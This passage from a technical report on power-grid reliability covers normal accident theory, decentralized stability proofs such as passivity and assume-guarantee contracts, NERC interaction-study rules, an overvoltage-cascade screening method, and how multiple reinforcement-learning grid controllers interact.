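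The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a more pessimistic conclusion after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal accidents" and argued that society should not build such systems if the accidents would be catastrophic.

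Perrow also thought that extra safety devices could make things worse. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The San Onofre scheme, which was meant to contain a disturbance but blacked out San Diego, fits this pattern.

Dulac and colleagues accept much of this argument but reject its conclusion. They think Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Designers can instead remove hazards or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart so that controllers have time to correct a mistake.

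In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that the theory covers very few accidents, uses ill-defined concepts and seems to be wrong in some crucial respects. The San Diego blackout illustrates the problem with the concepts. The line whose trip started the blackout had also tripped in July 2011 without causing a wider outage. The grid fit Perrow's broad description of a complex and tightly coupled system both times, so those two characteristics cannot explain why only one trip led to a blackout. Perrow also concentrated on accidents in which several parts fail independently, whereas an interaction failure can occur without any part failing.

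### Rules that come from a system proof

*Systematic SDP Search for Decentralized Stability Certificates* (2026) describes how a component rule can avoid these problems. Each device must meet a condition on how it responds at its terminals, chosen so that any set of compliant devices will be stable together on a network with known characteristics. Nobody then needs a model of the whole system or access to the manufacturers' control equations.

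The simplest such condition is small gain. Let γ₁ be the most that one system can magnify a signal, and γ₂ the most that a second system can. If they form a loop, a disturbance of size d comes back after one trip with a size of at most γ₁γ₂d, after two trips (γ₁γ₂)²d, and so on. When γ₁γ₂ is below 1, these contributions shrink and their total is at most:

d + γ₁γ₂d + (γ₁γ₂)²d + … = d/(1 − γ₁γ₂)

With γ₁γ₂ = 0.8, for example, the disturbance can never build up to more than five times its original size.

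An operator can turn this into a component rule by dividing the allowed loop gain among the inverters. Suppose a connection point has room for 10 MW of inverters, and the operator wants a total loop gain of at most 0.8. It can allow each inverter to contribute 0.08 per megawatt. An engineer can then check that a 3 MW plant stays within its allowance of 0.24 without knowing who else will connect. The operator still has to track the total capacity connected, because if it lets 13 MW connect, the loop gain could reach 1.04 even with every plant in compliance.

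The drawback of a small-gain test is that it permits only weak control. If the loop gain has to stay below 1, the inverters in the earlier model cannot remove more than half of the voltage error. Many useful controllers need a stronger response, and some of them would be stable despite failing the test.

### Passivity

A passive device never puts out more energy than it has taken in. If V is the energy it stores, and u and y are the voltage and current at its terminals, then V can rise no faster than power flows in:

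dV/dt ≤ u·y

Now connect two passive devices so that any power leaving one enters the other. Their power flows cancel, so u₁y₁ + u₂y₂ = 0. Adding the two inequalities gives:

d(V₁ + V₂)/dt ≤ 0

The total stored energy cannot grow, so an oscillation cannot grow either. If one of the devices also loses energy, the oscillation dies away. For example, a capacitor and an inductor can pass 10 joules back and forth. If resistance absorbs a fifth of the remaining energy in each swing, the total falls to 8 joules, then 6.4, then about 5.1.

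The same argument works for any number of passive devices, so the operator does not have to count them. The wind turbines that fed the 2009 Texas oscillation would also have failed a passivity test.

Real inverters are rarely passive at every frequency, but the network can make up for a small deficit of passivity. Huang and colleagues measure each inverter's surplus or deficit with an index ρ, and the network's with an index ν. For one type of inverter control, they prove that the system is stable if ρ + ν is above zero for every inverter. If the network has a surplus of 0.5, inverters with deficits of 0.3 and 0.4 each meet this condition, but the proof doesn't apply if any inverter has a deficit of 0.6.

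Pendharkar, in *Resonance stability in Electrical Railway Systems*, explains that older locomotives were passive at all frequencies. In the 1990s, trains with electronic drives, which can feed energy back into the supply, led to instability in Switzerland. The railway industry responded with an empirical rule that the power supply should have no resonance at frequencies where a train can put out energy. Manufacturers usually apply this rule as a cut-off frequency above which the train must be passive.

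Pendharkar later supplied a proof in which a number k bounds how active a train can be. For n identical trains, k becomes nk. In the proof's simplest condition, the square of the supply's impedance must stay below a limit proportional to 1/(nk), so going from one train to four halves the permitted impedance. The number of trains matters here because the rule allows them to be active at low frequencies.

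Under Bane NOR's *Requirements on rolling stock in Norway and Sweden regarding EMC*, trains must be passive above 90 hertz. This rule doesn't cover a poorly damped oscillation at about 1.6 hertz in some of the converters that supply the tracks. To get approval, manufacturers must also submit a simulation study of these slow oscillations and test the train in mixed traffic.

Rules for electricity grids have begun to include passivity as well. Huang and colleagues give three examples for grid-forming inverters, which set their own voltage and frequency instead of following the grid's:

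| Source of the rule | Frequencies at which the inverter must be passive (hertz) |
|---|---|
| NERC | 0 to 300 |
| Fingrid, the Finnish grid operator | 0 to 47 and 53 to 250 |
| UNIFI, a US research consortium | about 4 to 40 |

Showing that a system is passive over only part of the frequency range does not prove that it is stable. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated an inverter on two different networks in *Relative-Degree Wall Restricts Passivity-Based Stability Analysis in Inverter-Dominant Grids*. Both cases were passive at low frequencies, but only one was stable, because they behaved differently at higher frequencies. A rule for part of the range can still prevent some oscillations, but guaranteeing stability requires another condition that covers the remaining frequencies.

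### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract is a guarantee that a component will stay within stated limits as long as its surroundings do. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares such contracts to component datasheets. An engineer can combine the contracts to work out a specification for the whole system without knowing how each component works inside.

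Suppose two neighbouring areas of a grid make these promises:

- Area A will keep its voltage within 2% of normal as long as area B stays within 3%.
- Area B will keep its voltage within 3% of normal as long as area A stays within 2%.

This reasoning works, though it looks circular, if both areas start within their limits and neither can affect the other instantly. For the arrangement to fail, one area would have to leave its limits first. Until that moment the other area was within its own limits, so the first area's guarantee applied and it could not have left. If area B could guarantee only 4%, it would no longer meet area A's condition, and the proof would fail.

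*Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Network Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to find contracts that fit together. For each part of a network, the method calculates a set of safe conditions that the part's controller can always maintain. If the contract is valid, these sets combine into a safe set for the whole network. In simulations of a power grid, including recovery from severe disturbances, the grid stayed within its safe limits.

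*Formal Control of New England 39-Bus Test System* (2023) used contracts to design separate controllers for different areas of a standard test grid, with a guarantee for the whole network. It left random behaviour, resilience and voltage control to future research, so the method did not yet cover a cascade like the one in Spain.

### Do the proofs survive a real grid?

The three kinds of proof cope differently with the problems that real grids present:

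| Problem | Small gain | Passivity | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers amplify an oscillation | Prevents it | Prevents it | Limit it, if the contract includes it |
| Devices respond late | Still holds | Usually fails at high frequencies | Hold if the promises allow for the delay |
| Relays disconnect equipment in sequence | Does not cover it | Does not cover it | Cover only the trips in the contract |
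| The network changes | Needs a new loop gain | Needs a new check of the network | Need a check that the promises still fit |
| One device breaks its rule | Holds only if there is enough margin | Holds only if there is enough margin | Hold only if its neighbours' conditions are still true |

A fixed delay does not affect a small-gain proof, because it changes when a signal arrives but not how large it is. A passivity proof, however, depends on timing. If a device that should absorb energy responds 1 millisecond late, its response to a 500 hertz signal is half a cycle late. The response is therefore reversed, and the device supplies energy instead.

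Even without a pure delay, each stage of an inverter's control typically adds up to 90 degrees of lag at very high frequencies. Peng and colleagues show that existing passivity methods can handle two such stages but not three, so the methods cannot be applied to many detailed inverter models. They extended one method to three stages and outlined how to reach four. Combining conditions may work better. Huang and colleagues describe a proof that requires either small gain or a generalised form of passivity at each frequency. Designers could then rely on passivity at low frequencies and keep the gain small at high ones, where delay is most harmful.

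An inaccurate model is more dangerous, because a proof based on it can certify an unstable system as stable. Huang and colleagues compare three models of the same type of network, and the simpler ones make it look safer because they leave more out. With the simplest model, the proof places no conditions on the inverters. A more realistic model requires an upper limit on one setting, and the most detailed requires eight separate inequalities.

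They tested this by simulating three inverters on a small grid with a slight increase in demand. Two of the inverters always met the detailed conditions. The grid was stable when the third met them too, but became unstable when it met only the middle model's conditions or none at all. A single inverter that fails the detailed conditions can therefore undo the guarantee for its compliant neighbours, which matters because relays at some Spanish plants apparently did not comply with the rules in 2025.

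The operating conditions matter too. Wang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Stability Certificates in IBR-Dominated Grids*, found that inverters have less freedom when lines are heavily loaded. Take two identical inverters joined by one line, with the same voltage at each end. The condition that Wang and colleagues derive then simplifies to:

k ≤ 1/[2B(1/cos θ − 1)]

Here k is how strongly each inverter changes its voltage in response to reactive power, B is the strength of the line, and θ is the phase angle between its ends, which grows as the line carries more power. Increasing θ from 20 to 40 degrees raises the power by 88% and cuts the largest certified k by 79%. The proof no longer covers a stronger response, though it may still be stable. Certificates based on a lightly loaded grid can therefore be too optimistic when the grid is under the most stress.

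The biggest gap in these proofs is sudden trips, since most of the proofs cover small disturbances around a normal operating point. Huang and colleagues also have a proof for large disturbances with one type of inverter control. When they halved the grid voltage in a simulation and kept it there, three inverters that met the condition settled at a new operating point, while inverters with a poorly matched control setting became unstable. But the proof assumes that a suitable operating point exists and that the inverters stay connected. The simulated dip caused a large surge of current, which might make a real inverter disconnect to protect itself.

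The damage in San Diego came from overloaded equipment and current thresholds, and did not require a growing oscillation. Small-gain and passivity proofs would not have prevented it, because a passive device can still trip at the wrong time. A contract could have covered the San Onofre scheme if it had included the 8,000-amp threshold and the trips that could push the current past it. But writing that contract would have required the study that Edison never did.

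### Ride-through curves as contracts

A ride-through curve is a practical version of a contract. The grid's relays must clear faults quickly enough to keep any voltage dip within the curve, and each device must stay connected during such a dip. An engineer can test whether one device does this in a laboratory, but the numbers that define the curve have to come from the grid, including how long its relays take to clear a fault and how much generation or load it can safely lose at once.

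If both sides keep their promises, a dip within the curve cannot cause a mass disconnection, however many devices there are. Compliant devices do not use the reserve, so there is no risk of counting the same reserve several times. The grid may still be unstable, because a device can stay connected and feed an oscillation. The curve also covers only the events its designers thought of, which is why PJM's draft for data centres needed a separate ban on counting dips.

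The highest voltage that the grid is allowed to reach also needs to be some margin below the voltage at which plants may disconnect. Spain's rules left no margin for some plants, which could lawfully disconnect at that highest allowed voltage.

Australian regulators have similarly tried to set requirements for both generators and the strength of the grid they connect to. AEMC (2020) set out a plan to require new generators to remain stable on a weaker grid, which would reduce the support that network companies have to pay for. Generators inside designated zones would pay a charge for the support they need, and those outside would have to provide their own. In August 2026, the Government of Western Australia's *Power System Security and Reliability (PSSR) Standards Review* (2026) paired new performance standards for inverters with a framework for maintaining grid strength.

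Such a plan works only while the network company meets its commitments. Suppose a plant is certified for short-circuit ratios of 3 or more, and the company promises to maintain at least 3. If a line goes out of service and the ratio falls to 2, as it did at the Texas wind plant in 2011, the plant would still pass its original test, but its certificate would no longer apply until the company restored the line or reduced the plant's output.

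## What does a system-level interaction study do, and how far can it be trusted?

A plant's certificate is valid only under certain grid conditions, which can change. Engineers use interaction studies to check whether those conditions still hold and what happens when many approved devices respond to the same disturbance. An interaction study is a system-level analysis of how several automatic schemes or controllers behave when connected together. A good study can find a dangerous combination before it causes a blackout, but it can also miss one because engineers choose which cases to run and rely on other companies' models.

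### The steps of a study

Consider a city that uses 1,000 MW. A local power plant supplies 400 MW, and a tie line from a neighbouring grid supplies the other 600 MW. Two automatic schemes protect the equipment:

- Scheme A cuts the plant's output by 300 MW if one of the plant's two lines fails, so that the other does not overload.
- Scheme B opens the tie line if its flow exceeds 850 MW.

A system-level interaction study examines how schemes that have each passed their own test behave together. Engineers first list every scheme, relay and controller that could affect the area, including those of neighbouring companies. They collect each device's settings, delays and computer model. They then choose starting conditions, such as a summer peak or a spring night with equipment out for maintenance, and a set of disturbances to apply under each condition.

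One of those disturbances is the loss of a line at the plant. Scheme A cuts 300 MW, as its owner intended, and flow on the tie line rises to 900 MW to make up the difference. Scheme B then opens the tie line, also as intended, which leaves the city with 100 MW of supply for 1,000 MW of demand.

The engineers now change a setting and run the case again. Suppose scheme A can protect the remaining line by cutting only 200 MW. Flow on the tie line then reaches 800 MW and scheme B does not act. But on a winter evening the city uses 1,100 MW, so the tie line starts at 700 MW and reaches 900 MW after the cut, and the repair fails because scheme B acts. Raising scheme B's threshold to 950 MW would work in both seasons if the tie line can safely carry that much, but the engineers would have to check that nothing else overloads first.

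*NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, by Henneberg and Erwin, describes four basic studies that every remedial action scheme (RAS) needs. Engineers have to show that the scheme does its job, what happens if one of its components operates by mistake, what happens if one fails to operate, and that the scheme coordinates with other schemes, relays and controls. Only the coordination study would find the problem in the city, because no component there operated by mistake or failed.

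### From steady flows to real hardware

The city example is a very small power-flow study. This kind of simulation finds the voltages at which the power entering each substation equals the power leaving it. For a line with reactance X and negligible losses, the power depends on the voltages at its ends, V₁ and V₂, and on the phase angle θ between them:

P = V₁V₂ sin θ / X

A computer solves equations of this kind for the whole network at once. The solution shows which lines would be overloaded once the grid had settled after a disturbance, but not whether the grid would settle or which device would act first.

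Dynamic simulation accounts for time by recalculating the state of generators, controllers and relay timers every few milliseconds. The order of events can matter a great deal. In San Diego in 2011, for example, the S Line scheme did harm because it tripped generators before it opened the line.

Most dynamic simulations treat voltage as a smooth wave whose height and timing change gradually, so they miss changes within a single cycle, such as the distortion that caused false inverter readings during the Blue Cut fire. Electromagnetic transient simulation calculates the wave itself, often in steps of about 50 microseconds. At that step size, simulating ten seconds of grid time takes 200,000 steps, while a dynamic simulation with 2-millisecond steps takes 5,000.

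Engineers can also connect a real relay or controller to the simulator, a method called hardware-in-the-loop testing. The simulator calculates the voltages and currents at the device's terminals, and amplifiers reproduce them. The device responds as it would on the grid, and the simulator uses that response in its next step. This tests the software that will run on the grid, including any errors that a model would leave out. But the simulator has to run in real time, so ten thousand tests of ten seconds each would take almost 28 hours, even with no pauses. The laboratory also needs a copy of each device.

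### The North American rules

NERC's *PRC-012-2*, which FERC approved in September 2017, sets out a series of checks for each RAS:

| When | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Before a new or functionally modified scheme enters service | Reliability coordinator | Review the scheme and approve it once the owner has resolved any problems |
| At least every five full calendar years | Planning coordinator | Check that the scheme still works and avoids adverse interactions with other schemes, protection and controls |
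| Within 120 days of an operation, or of a failure to operate | Owner | Analyse how the scheme and the grid responded |
| At least every six full calendar years, or 12 for limited-impact schemes | Owner | Test that the scheme functions |

A reliability coordinator oversees the grid across a wide area, often covering many companies. NERC chose it as the reviewer partly because it can see how schemes in different areas might affect one another, and partly because it is independent of the schemes' owners. An owner may install a scheme to save money as well as to protect the grid, and the harm may fall on another company's customers. In 2011, Southern California Edison's unstudied scheme cut off a city served by another company.

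The reviewer should also be independent of the body that enforces the standards. Earlier rules had regional bodies such as WECC do the reviews. Henneberg and Erwin explain that FERC objected because those bodies also audit companies and enforce the standards. A regional body might have had to investigate a scheme it had approved.

The reliability coordinator, which does the initial review, still depends on the owner for the settings, the technical studies and an evaluation showing that the scheme avoids adverse interactions. It normally has four months to review this material and can ask for more. The planning coordinator does the check every five years, even though NERC cites possible business ties between owners and planning coordinators as a reason to give the initial review to someone else.

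The standard is also vague about interactions. If a component malfunction makes a scheme operate by mistake, the grid must meet five conditions, including staying stable and keeping voltages within limits. The standard lists no such conditions for adverse interactions and sets no minimum number of combinations to examine. Two planning coordinators could therefore do very different amounts of work and both comply.

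An owner can change a threshold without a new review if the scheme needs no other changes. NERC's example is raising a trigger from 1,000 to 1,100 amps. In the city example, moving scheme B's threshold from 950 MW back to 850 MW would make a winter blackout possible again. The check every five years should find this, but the next one might be years away.

Schemes get lighter treatment if they have "limited impact", meaning they cannot contribute to a cascade by operating inadvertently or by failing to operate. NERC initially placed the West's existing Local Area Protection Schemes in this group. The S Line scheme had been a Local Area Protection Scheme, and it contributed to a cascade by operating as designed, which the definition does not cover. The five-yearly interaction check still applies to limited-impact schemes, and it is the most relevant safeguard for a scheme like the S Line one.

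A separate standard, NERC's PRC-027-1, *Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults*, covers ordinary relays. It requires owners to have a process for choosing settings so that relays operate in the intended order. Texas RE's *NSRF* (2024) explains that the purpose is to disconnect as little of the grid as possible when a fault occurs.

Owners can either do a new coordination study at least every six calendar years, or compare the present fault current with a baseline at least that often and do a study only if it has changed by 15% or more. If the baseline is 20,000 amps, for example, a rise to 23,000 amps would require a study. The second option saves effort where little has changed, but it detects only changes that affect fault current.

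PRC-027-1 covers faults, so a coordination study can meet the standard without examining overloads like those that spread the 2003 and 2011 blackouts. A separate NERC standard covers how much load a relay must tolerate.

### Direct-current links with several manufacturers

These studies are harder when the engineer cannot see how a device works. This can happen with high-voltage direct-current links, which have a converter at each end to change alternating current into direct current or back again. Usually one manufacturer has supplied all the converters on a link and tested their controls together. But a direct-current network built in stages, perhaps to collect power from several offshore wind farms, may need converters from different manufacturers.

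Manufacturers treat their control software as a trade secret, so they usually supply sealed models. An engineer can apply a voltage to a sealed model and see what current it produces, but cannot read the code. The engineer can still simulate two manufacturers' models together and see whether they oscillate. The engineer can also apply a small ripple at one frequency after another and measure the response at the terminals, which provides the data needed for small-gain and passivity tests.

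When a simulation shows a problem, the engineer cannot see which part of the code is responsible, and each manufacturer can examine only its own converter. Each may be able to show that its converter meets its specifications. A sealed model may also leave out some protective trips or represent an older version of the software than the one in service.

In InterOPERA, a European project that began in 2023, manufacturers, grid operators and wind developers are developing common specifications for converters and using real-time simulation to test different manufacturers' controls together. Hardware tests let everyone see how the real controls respond while the manufacturers keep their code secret. But the tests don't settle who must change a controller, and pay for the change, when two controllers that meet the specification conflict.

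### Too many cases to simulate

Even with perfect models, a study would have many possible interactions to check. Twenty schemes form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Each group of three can act in six orders, which gives 6,840 sequences. Henneberg and Erwin counted 552 schemes in North America, including 282 in the West as of April 2016. Those 282 form 39,621 pairs and almost 3.7 million groups of three.

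Engineers can include all 20 schemes in a single model, and each run shows which ones act after a given disturbance, so they do not need a separate simulation for each group. Many schemes are also too far apart to affect one another. The difficulty is then choosing which disturbances to simulate. On a grid with 1,000 lines, transformers and generators, there are 1,000 ways to lose one and 499,500 ways to lose two. Studying every pair under 20 starting conditions would take about 10 million simulations.

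In one test by Alalem Albustami and Taha, 53 dynamic simulations of a large grid took 810 seconds on a single processor core, or about 15 seconds each. At that speed, 10 million simulations would take almost five years. More processors would help, but electromagnetic transient simulations would take much longer. Engineers therefore select the cases that seem most dangerous, and may not study a combination they didn't expect.

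### A faster search for overvoltage cascades

Alalem Albustami and Taha developed a method that quickly picks out the cases most in need of full simulation. It covers overvoltage cascades like the one in Spain. The method starts with each relay's margin, which is how far the voltage it measures is below its threshold. For each possible event j, the method calculates the largest voltage rise at relay i over a short period, usually one second, and divides this by the relay's margin. The result, K_ij, is the share of the margin that the event would use up. If K_ij is 1 or more, the voltage reaches the relay's threshold.

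The method then adds up these shares. Suppose a disturbance uses 110% of plant B's margin and 70% of plant C's. Plant B trips, and its loss uses another 40% of plant C's margin. The total for plant C is now 110%, so the method predicts that plant C will trip too, although neither event alone would have tripped it.

The calculation repeats until no more plants trip, which takes at most as many rounds as there are plants. With 20 plants, it needs only 380 figures for the effect of one plant's trip on another, even though more than a million groups of plants could trip. It needs so few because it assumes that the effects of separate trips add together. Adding them usually overestimates how far a cascade spreads, because the voltage peaks may come at different times.

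If a relay's total stays safely below 1, the method certifies that the event will not trip it during the period studied. If the settings or measurements are too uncertain, the method reports insufficient data.

Alalem Albustami and Taha compared the method with full dynamic simulations on four standard test grids and on a synthetic grid with 2,000 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect. They added wind and solar plants with overvoltage relays to each. An event counted as dangerous if it caused at least one further plant to trip during the period studied:

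| Test | Simulations | Dangerous events | Dangerous events flagged | Safe events flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four standard grids | 185 | 55 | 55 | 5 |
| 2,000-bus grid, base conditions | 318 | 77 | 77 | 4 |
| 2,000-bus grid, stressed conditions | 74 | 33 | 33 | 11 |

No certified plant tripped within the period studied. Two of the 74 stressed simulations stopped early, so the results exclude them. Under base conditions, the method was roughly 7 to 12 times as fast as simulating every event on the 2,000-bus grid.

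It was much better at predicting the start of a cascade than how far it would spread. On the four standard grids, it correctly predicted 372 plant trips but also predicted 264 that did not happen, nearly all of them later in a cascade. An operator could use it to decide which events to simulate in full, but should not rely on its estimate of how many plants would disconnect.

The certificates also cover only a limited time. On one of the standard grids, the method certified that disconnecting a large load would cause no trips for two seconds. In the full simulation, all four plants tripped between 2.4 and 2.9 seconds after the disconnection.

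The method can also search for a fast change in reactive power that would stop a cascade. On the standard grids, it found one for 34 of the 60 events that it predicted would push another relay to its threshold. In most of the other cases, the voltage jumped past the threshold before any control could respond. Engineers would have to prevent these cascades in advance, for example by postponing a switching operation.

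### An Iberian-style collapse without bad settings

The investigation of the Iberian blackout left open whether such a cascade can start when every relay has an acceptable setting, and the 2,000-bus tests also bear on that question. Alalem Albustami and Taha took the protection settings for their plants and generators from technical standards, except that the plant representing the one near Granada had an extra relay with no delay.

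They then reduced renewable output by 708 MW over 48 seconds, as happened in Spain. The first plant tripped after about 15 seconds. Fourteen more plants, all on standard settings, tripped in the next two seconds, before the Granada plant tripped. The area separated from the rest of the grid 4.1 seconds after the first trip and then collapsed. When the plants controlled voltage instead of running at a fixed power factor, none of them tripped.

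This supports the view that devices with standard settings can together produce such a cascade. It is weaker evidence about Spain itself, because Alalem Albustami and Taha used a synthetic grid, adjusted to resemble the Iberian grid as it was before the blackout. They added a surplus of reactive power, weakened the links to neighbouring areas and placed the most exposed plant just 0.01 per unit below its threshold. In 57 simulations of the base conditions and variations on them, the area never separated.

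### When the models are wrong

The method and the full simulations used the same plant models. If a model left out a relay or had the wrong setting, both would probably give the same wrong answer. Alalem Albustami and Taha acknowledge that they have not yet compared the method with measurements from a real grid.

Small errors in the data can prevent the method from certifying events. With good measurements at each plant, it certified 110 of the 185 events on the standard grids. When the relay thresholds were uncertain by 0.01 per unit, it certified none on two of the grids and only one on a third. With measurements from the transmission network alone, it certified none of the 185. It is sensible not to certify events based on poor data, but this means a grid operator needs accurate settings and measurements from plants it does not own.

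An ordinary study may give no such warning. Before the Iberian blackout, the voltage near Granada rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute. According to Alalem Albustami and Taha, the expert panel's steady-state models could reproduce only 3 to 4 kV of this rise. A study using those models would have shown that a relay with a 10 kV margin was safe, but the actual rise would have taken the voltage well past the relay's threshold.

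Models of inverters have repeatedly proved inaccurate. In May 2025, NERC issued its highest level of alert on inverter-based plants, after a series of disturbances since 2016 in which plants cut their output and planning studies had failed to predict it. Simulations of the 2017 oscillations in Texas also erred in the other direction, predicting trips in one event where none occurred. An inaccurate model can therefore lead a company to spend money on the wrong problem, as well as give false reassurance.

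Large computing sites now raise similar concerns, and the May 2026 alert covers their instruments as well as their models (NERC, 2026). Engineers need recordings from these instruments to check a model and correct it, and the panel lacked such recordings for some of the Iberian trips.

### Do studies prevent failures?

Direct evidence that reviews catch dangerous interactions is hard to find, because an interaction that engineers correct before a scheme enters service causes no disturbance to investigate. NERC's *PRC-012-2* requires reliability coordinators to keep a database of schemes, but the required entries cover each scheme's purpose, actions and review dates, not the problems that reviewers found. The database therefore cannot be used to count the dangerous interactions that reviews have caught.

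Studies done after blackouts provide some indirect, mixed evidence of how far interaction studies can be trusted. After the San Diego blackout, the inquiry's simulations exposed a danger in the San Onofre scheme that its owner could have found beforehand, but SDG&E's simulation wrongly showed that load shedding would have prevented the city's blackout. Both studies covered the same grid but needed different details to get the right answer.

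The most regular statistics concern misoperations. ReliabilityFirst explains that NERC calculates the rate as misoperations divided by all protection system operations. The figures in NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) give these rates for North America:

| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
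| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

NERC found that the 2024 decline in misoperations was statistically significant. The rate in the West was also fairly low in the last quarter of 2025, at 4.3% (53 misoperations in 1,223 operations), according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*. This progress matters because misoperations can make other failures worse, and Sticht cites the view that they have increased the severity of most cascading outages.

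The misoperation rate can change for other reasons, though. In 2024 misoperations fell by 3% while operations rose by 8%, so most of the improvement came from the increase in operations. Companies have also worked on the problem in ways that have little to do with interaction studies. Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, reports that the rate in the Midwest fell to nearly 6% in 2024, its lowest in six years, after continuing efforts to reduce misoperations.

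More importantly, the rate does not count interaction failures. A relay that trips as set during a cascade counts as a correct operation, so it lowers the rate. If 100 relays had blacked out a region in 2024 by tripping as set, the North American rate would have fallen from 5.60% to 5.57%. The figures also leave out remedial action schemes and the protection inside data centres.

NERC's analysis of larger events is more informative. Of the 60 transmission-related events that met its reporting criteria in 2024, 34 involved misoperations. Some of the other 26 may have been interaction failures, although storms or broken equipment could explain others. NERC also lists "system interactions not considered or identified" among the five leading human and organisational root causes of events from 2020 to 2024. The same five causes led the list for 2019 to 2023, so the problem has persisted even as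 the misoperation rate has fallen.

In its next assessment, which the American Public Power Association (2026) summarised in June, NERC found measurable improvements in reliability but also new risks reducing the margin for error, and called for the industry to get better at anticipating and modelling those risks. A NERC working group plans to publish its first annual analysis of misoperations by the end of 2026. Slides from ERCOT (2026) describe it as a detailed look at events for protection engineers, with less emphasis on metrics. The analysis should help engineers learn from individual cases, but it will still be about devices that did not meet their specifications.

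The reviews that owners must carry out after each RAS operation could fill part of this gap. NERC's *PRC-012-2* requires them to check separately whether the scheme responded as designed and whether its operation had an unintended or adverse effect on the grid. Owners have to send the results to the reliability coordinator only if they find a deficiency, and the standard does not require anyone to publish them. An annual count of schemes that responded as designed but harmed the grid would be a much better measure of interaction failures than the misoperation rate.

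## What happens when learned controllers share a power grid?

An interaction study depends on knowing how each device will respond. Learned controllers are harder to predict because their rules are usually neural networks. When developers retrain one controller, they also change the conditions for every other controller on the grid. Researchers have begun to test groups of learned controllers in simulation. In one experiment, batteries that each improved the voltage when working alone pushed it below its limit when working together.

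### How a controller learns to steady a grid

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives a score called a reward after each one, and adjusts its rule to raise the total:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If γ is 0.5 and the controller acts every 15 minutes, a penalty an hour away counts one-sixteenth as much as an immediate one.

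Three recent experiments applied learned controllers to power grids. *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems* (Nadeem, Bahavarnia and Taha, 2025) trained a single controller to damp oscillations by adjusting every power plant. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (Liu, Giraldo and colleagues, 2025) trained batteries to regulate voltage. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) trained ten controllers to steady generators after a fault.

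| | Damping controller | Battery controller | Generator controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes | The state of every power plant and motor load | Its own site's demand, voltage and battery charge | Its generator's frequency and angle, its own last command, and two neighbours' frequencies |
| Changes | Plants' voltage and power settings | Battery charging and discharging | Charging and discharging of an energy store beside the generator |
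| Loses reward for | Deviations from normal, and control effort | Voltage near or outside its limits, and battery power used | Deviations at any of the ten generators, control effort, abrupt changes, and loss of synchronism |

Voltage limits are typically 5% either side of normal, according to *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026).

Developers usually train a controller in simulation because it has to make mistakes to learn. Unbounded random actions would destabilise even a simulated grid, so Nadeem and colleagues kept voltage settings within 5% of normal and power settings within 10%. Training on the smaller of their two test grids took 4,000 episodes of up to 20 seconds each. That is up to 800,000 trial actions over 22 hours of grid time, which no operator would allow on a live network.

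The results then depend on the simulation. Nadeem and colleagues warn that a rule learned on a simplified model may be unstable on a more detailed one. Their method does not need the grid's equations in a form an engineer can solve, but the simulator still has to contain them.

They also compared the learned controller with one from a conventional design method. When demand on the smaller grid jumped by 70%, average frequency deviated by 0.36% with the learned controller, 0.40% with the conventional one and 1.5% with neither. Training took more than six hours, while the conventional method took 2.2 seconds. Unlike the learned controller, the conventional one came with a stability proof, though the method needed an accurate model of the grid.

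### Each controller is part of the others' surroundings

Suppose two learned controllers share a grid. The grid's next state, s′, depends on its present state s and on both controllers' actions, a₁ and a₂. For controller 1, the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a₁ is:

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) × π₂(a₂ | s)

The sum is over every action controller 2 might take, and π₂ is controller 2's rule for choosing an action. If developers retrain controller 2, P₁ changes even though the physics in P stays the same. Controller 1 may then perform badly even though nobody has changed it.

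The same problem, called non-stationarity, arises when several controllers train at once, because each adapts to neighbours that are also changing. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) notes that it can make training unstable.

For example, suppose a street has three batteries, and its voltage would be 1.06 per unit without them. The permitted range is 0.95 to 1.05. Each battery, trained alone, learns to charge hard enough to lower the voltage by 0.04, to 1.02. When all three operate together, they lower it by 0.12, to 0.94, which is below the permitted range.

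Training them together can prevent this, but it may leave them dependent on one another. One battery might learn to correct the voltage alone while the other two learn to stay idle. If its owner later retrains it to use the battery less, the voltage goes back to 1.06.

A common way to train controllers together is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, an extra network called a critic takes in every controller's measurements and estimates how well the group is doing. Developers discard the critic afterwards, and each controller acts on what it can measure or receive from its neighbours. Research on voltage control also usually trains controllers jointly. A benchmark in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires 6, 22 or 38 solar inverters to cooperate on networks of 33, 141 or 322 buses respectively.

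*Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier experiment on a five-bus grid with one controller per substation. Independent and dependent versions of the same learning method both reached the best possible score. But learners called "independent" normally still train side by side in one simulation, so they can adapt to each other. Controllers from different manufacturers, installed years apart, would not have that chance.

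### Ten controllers trained together

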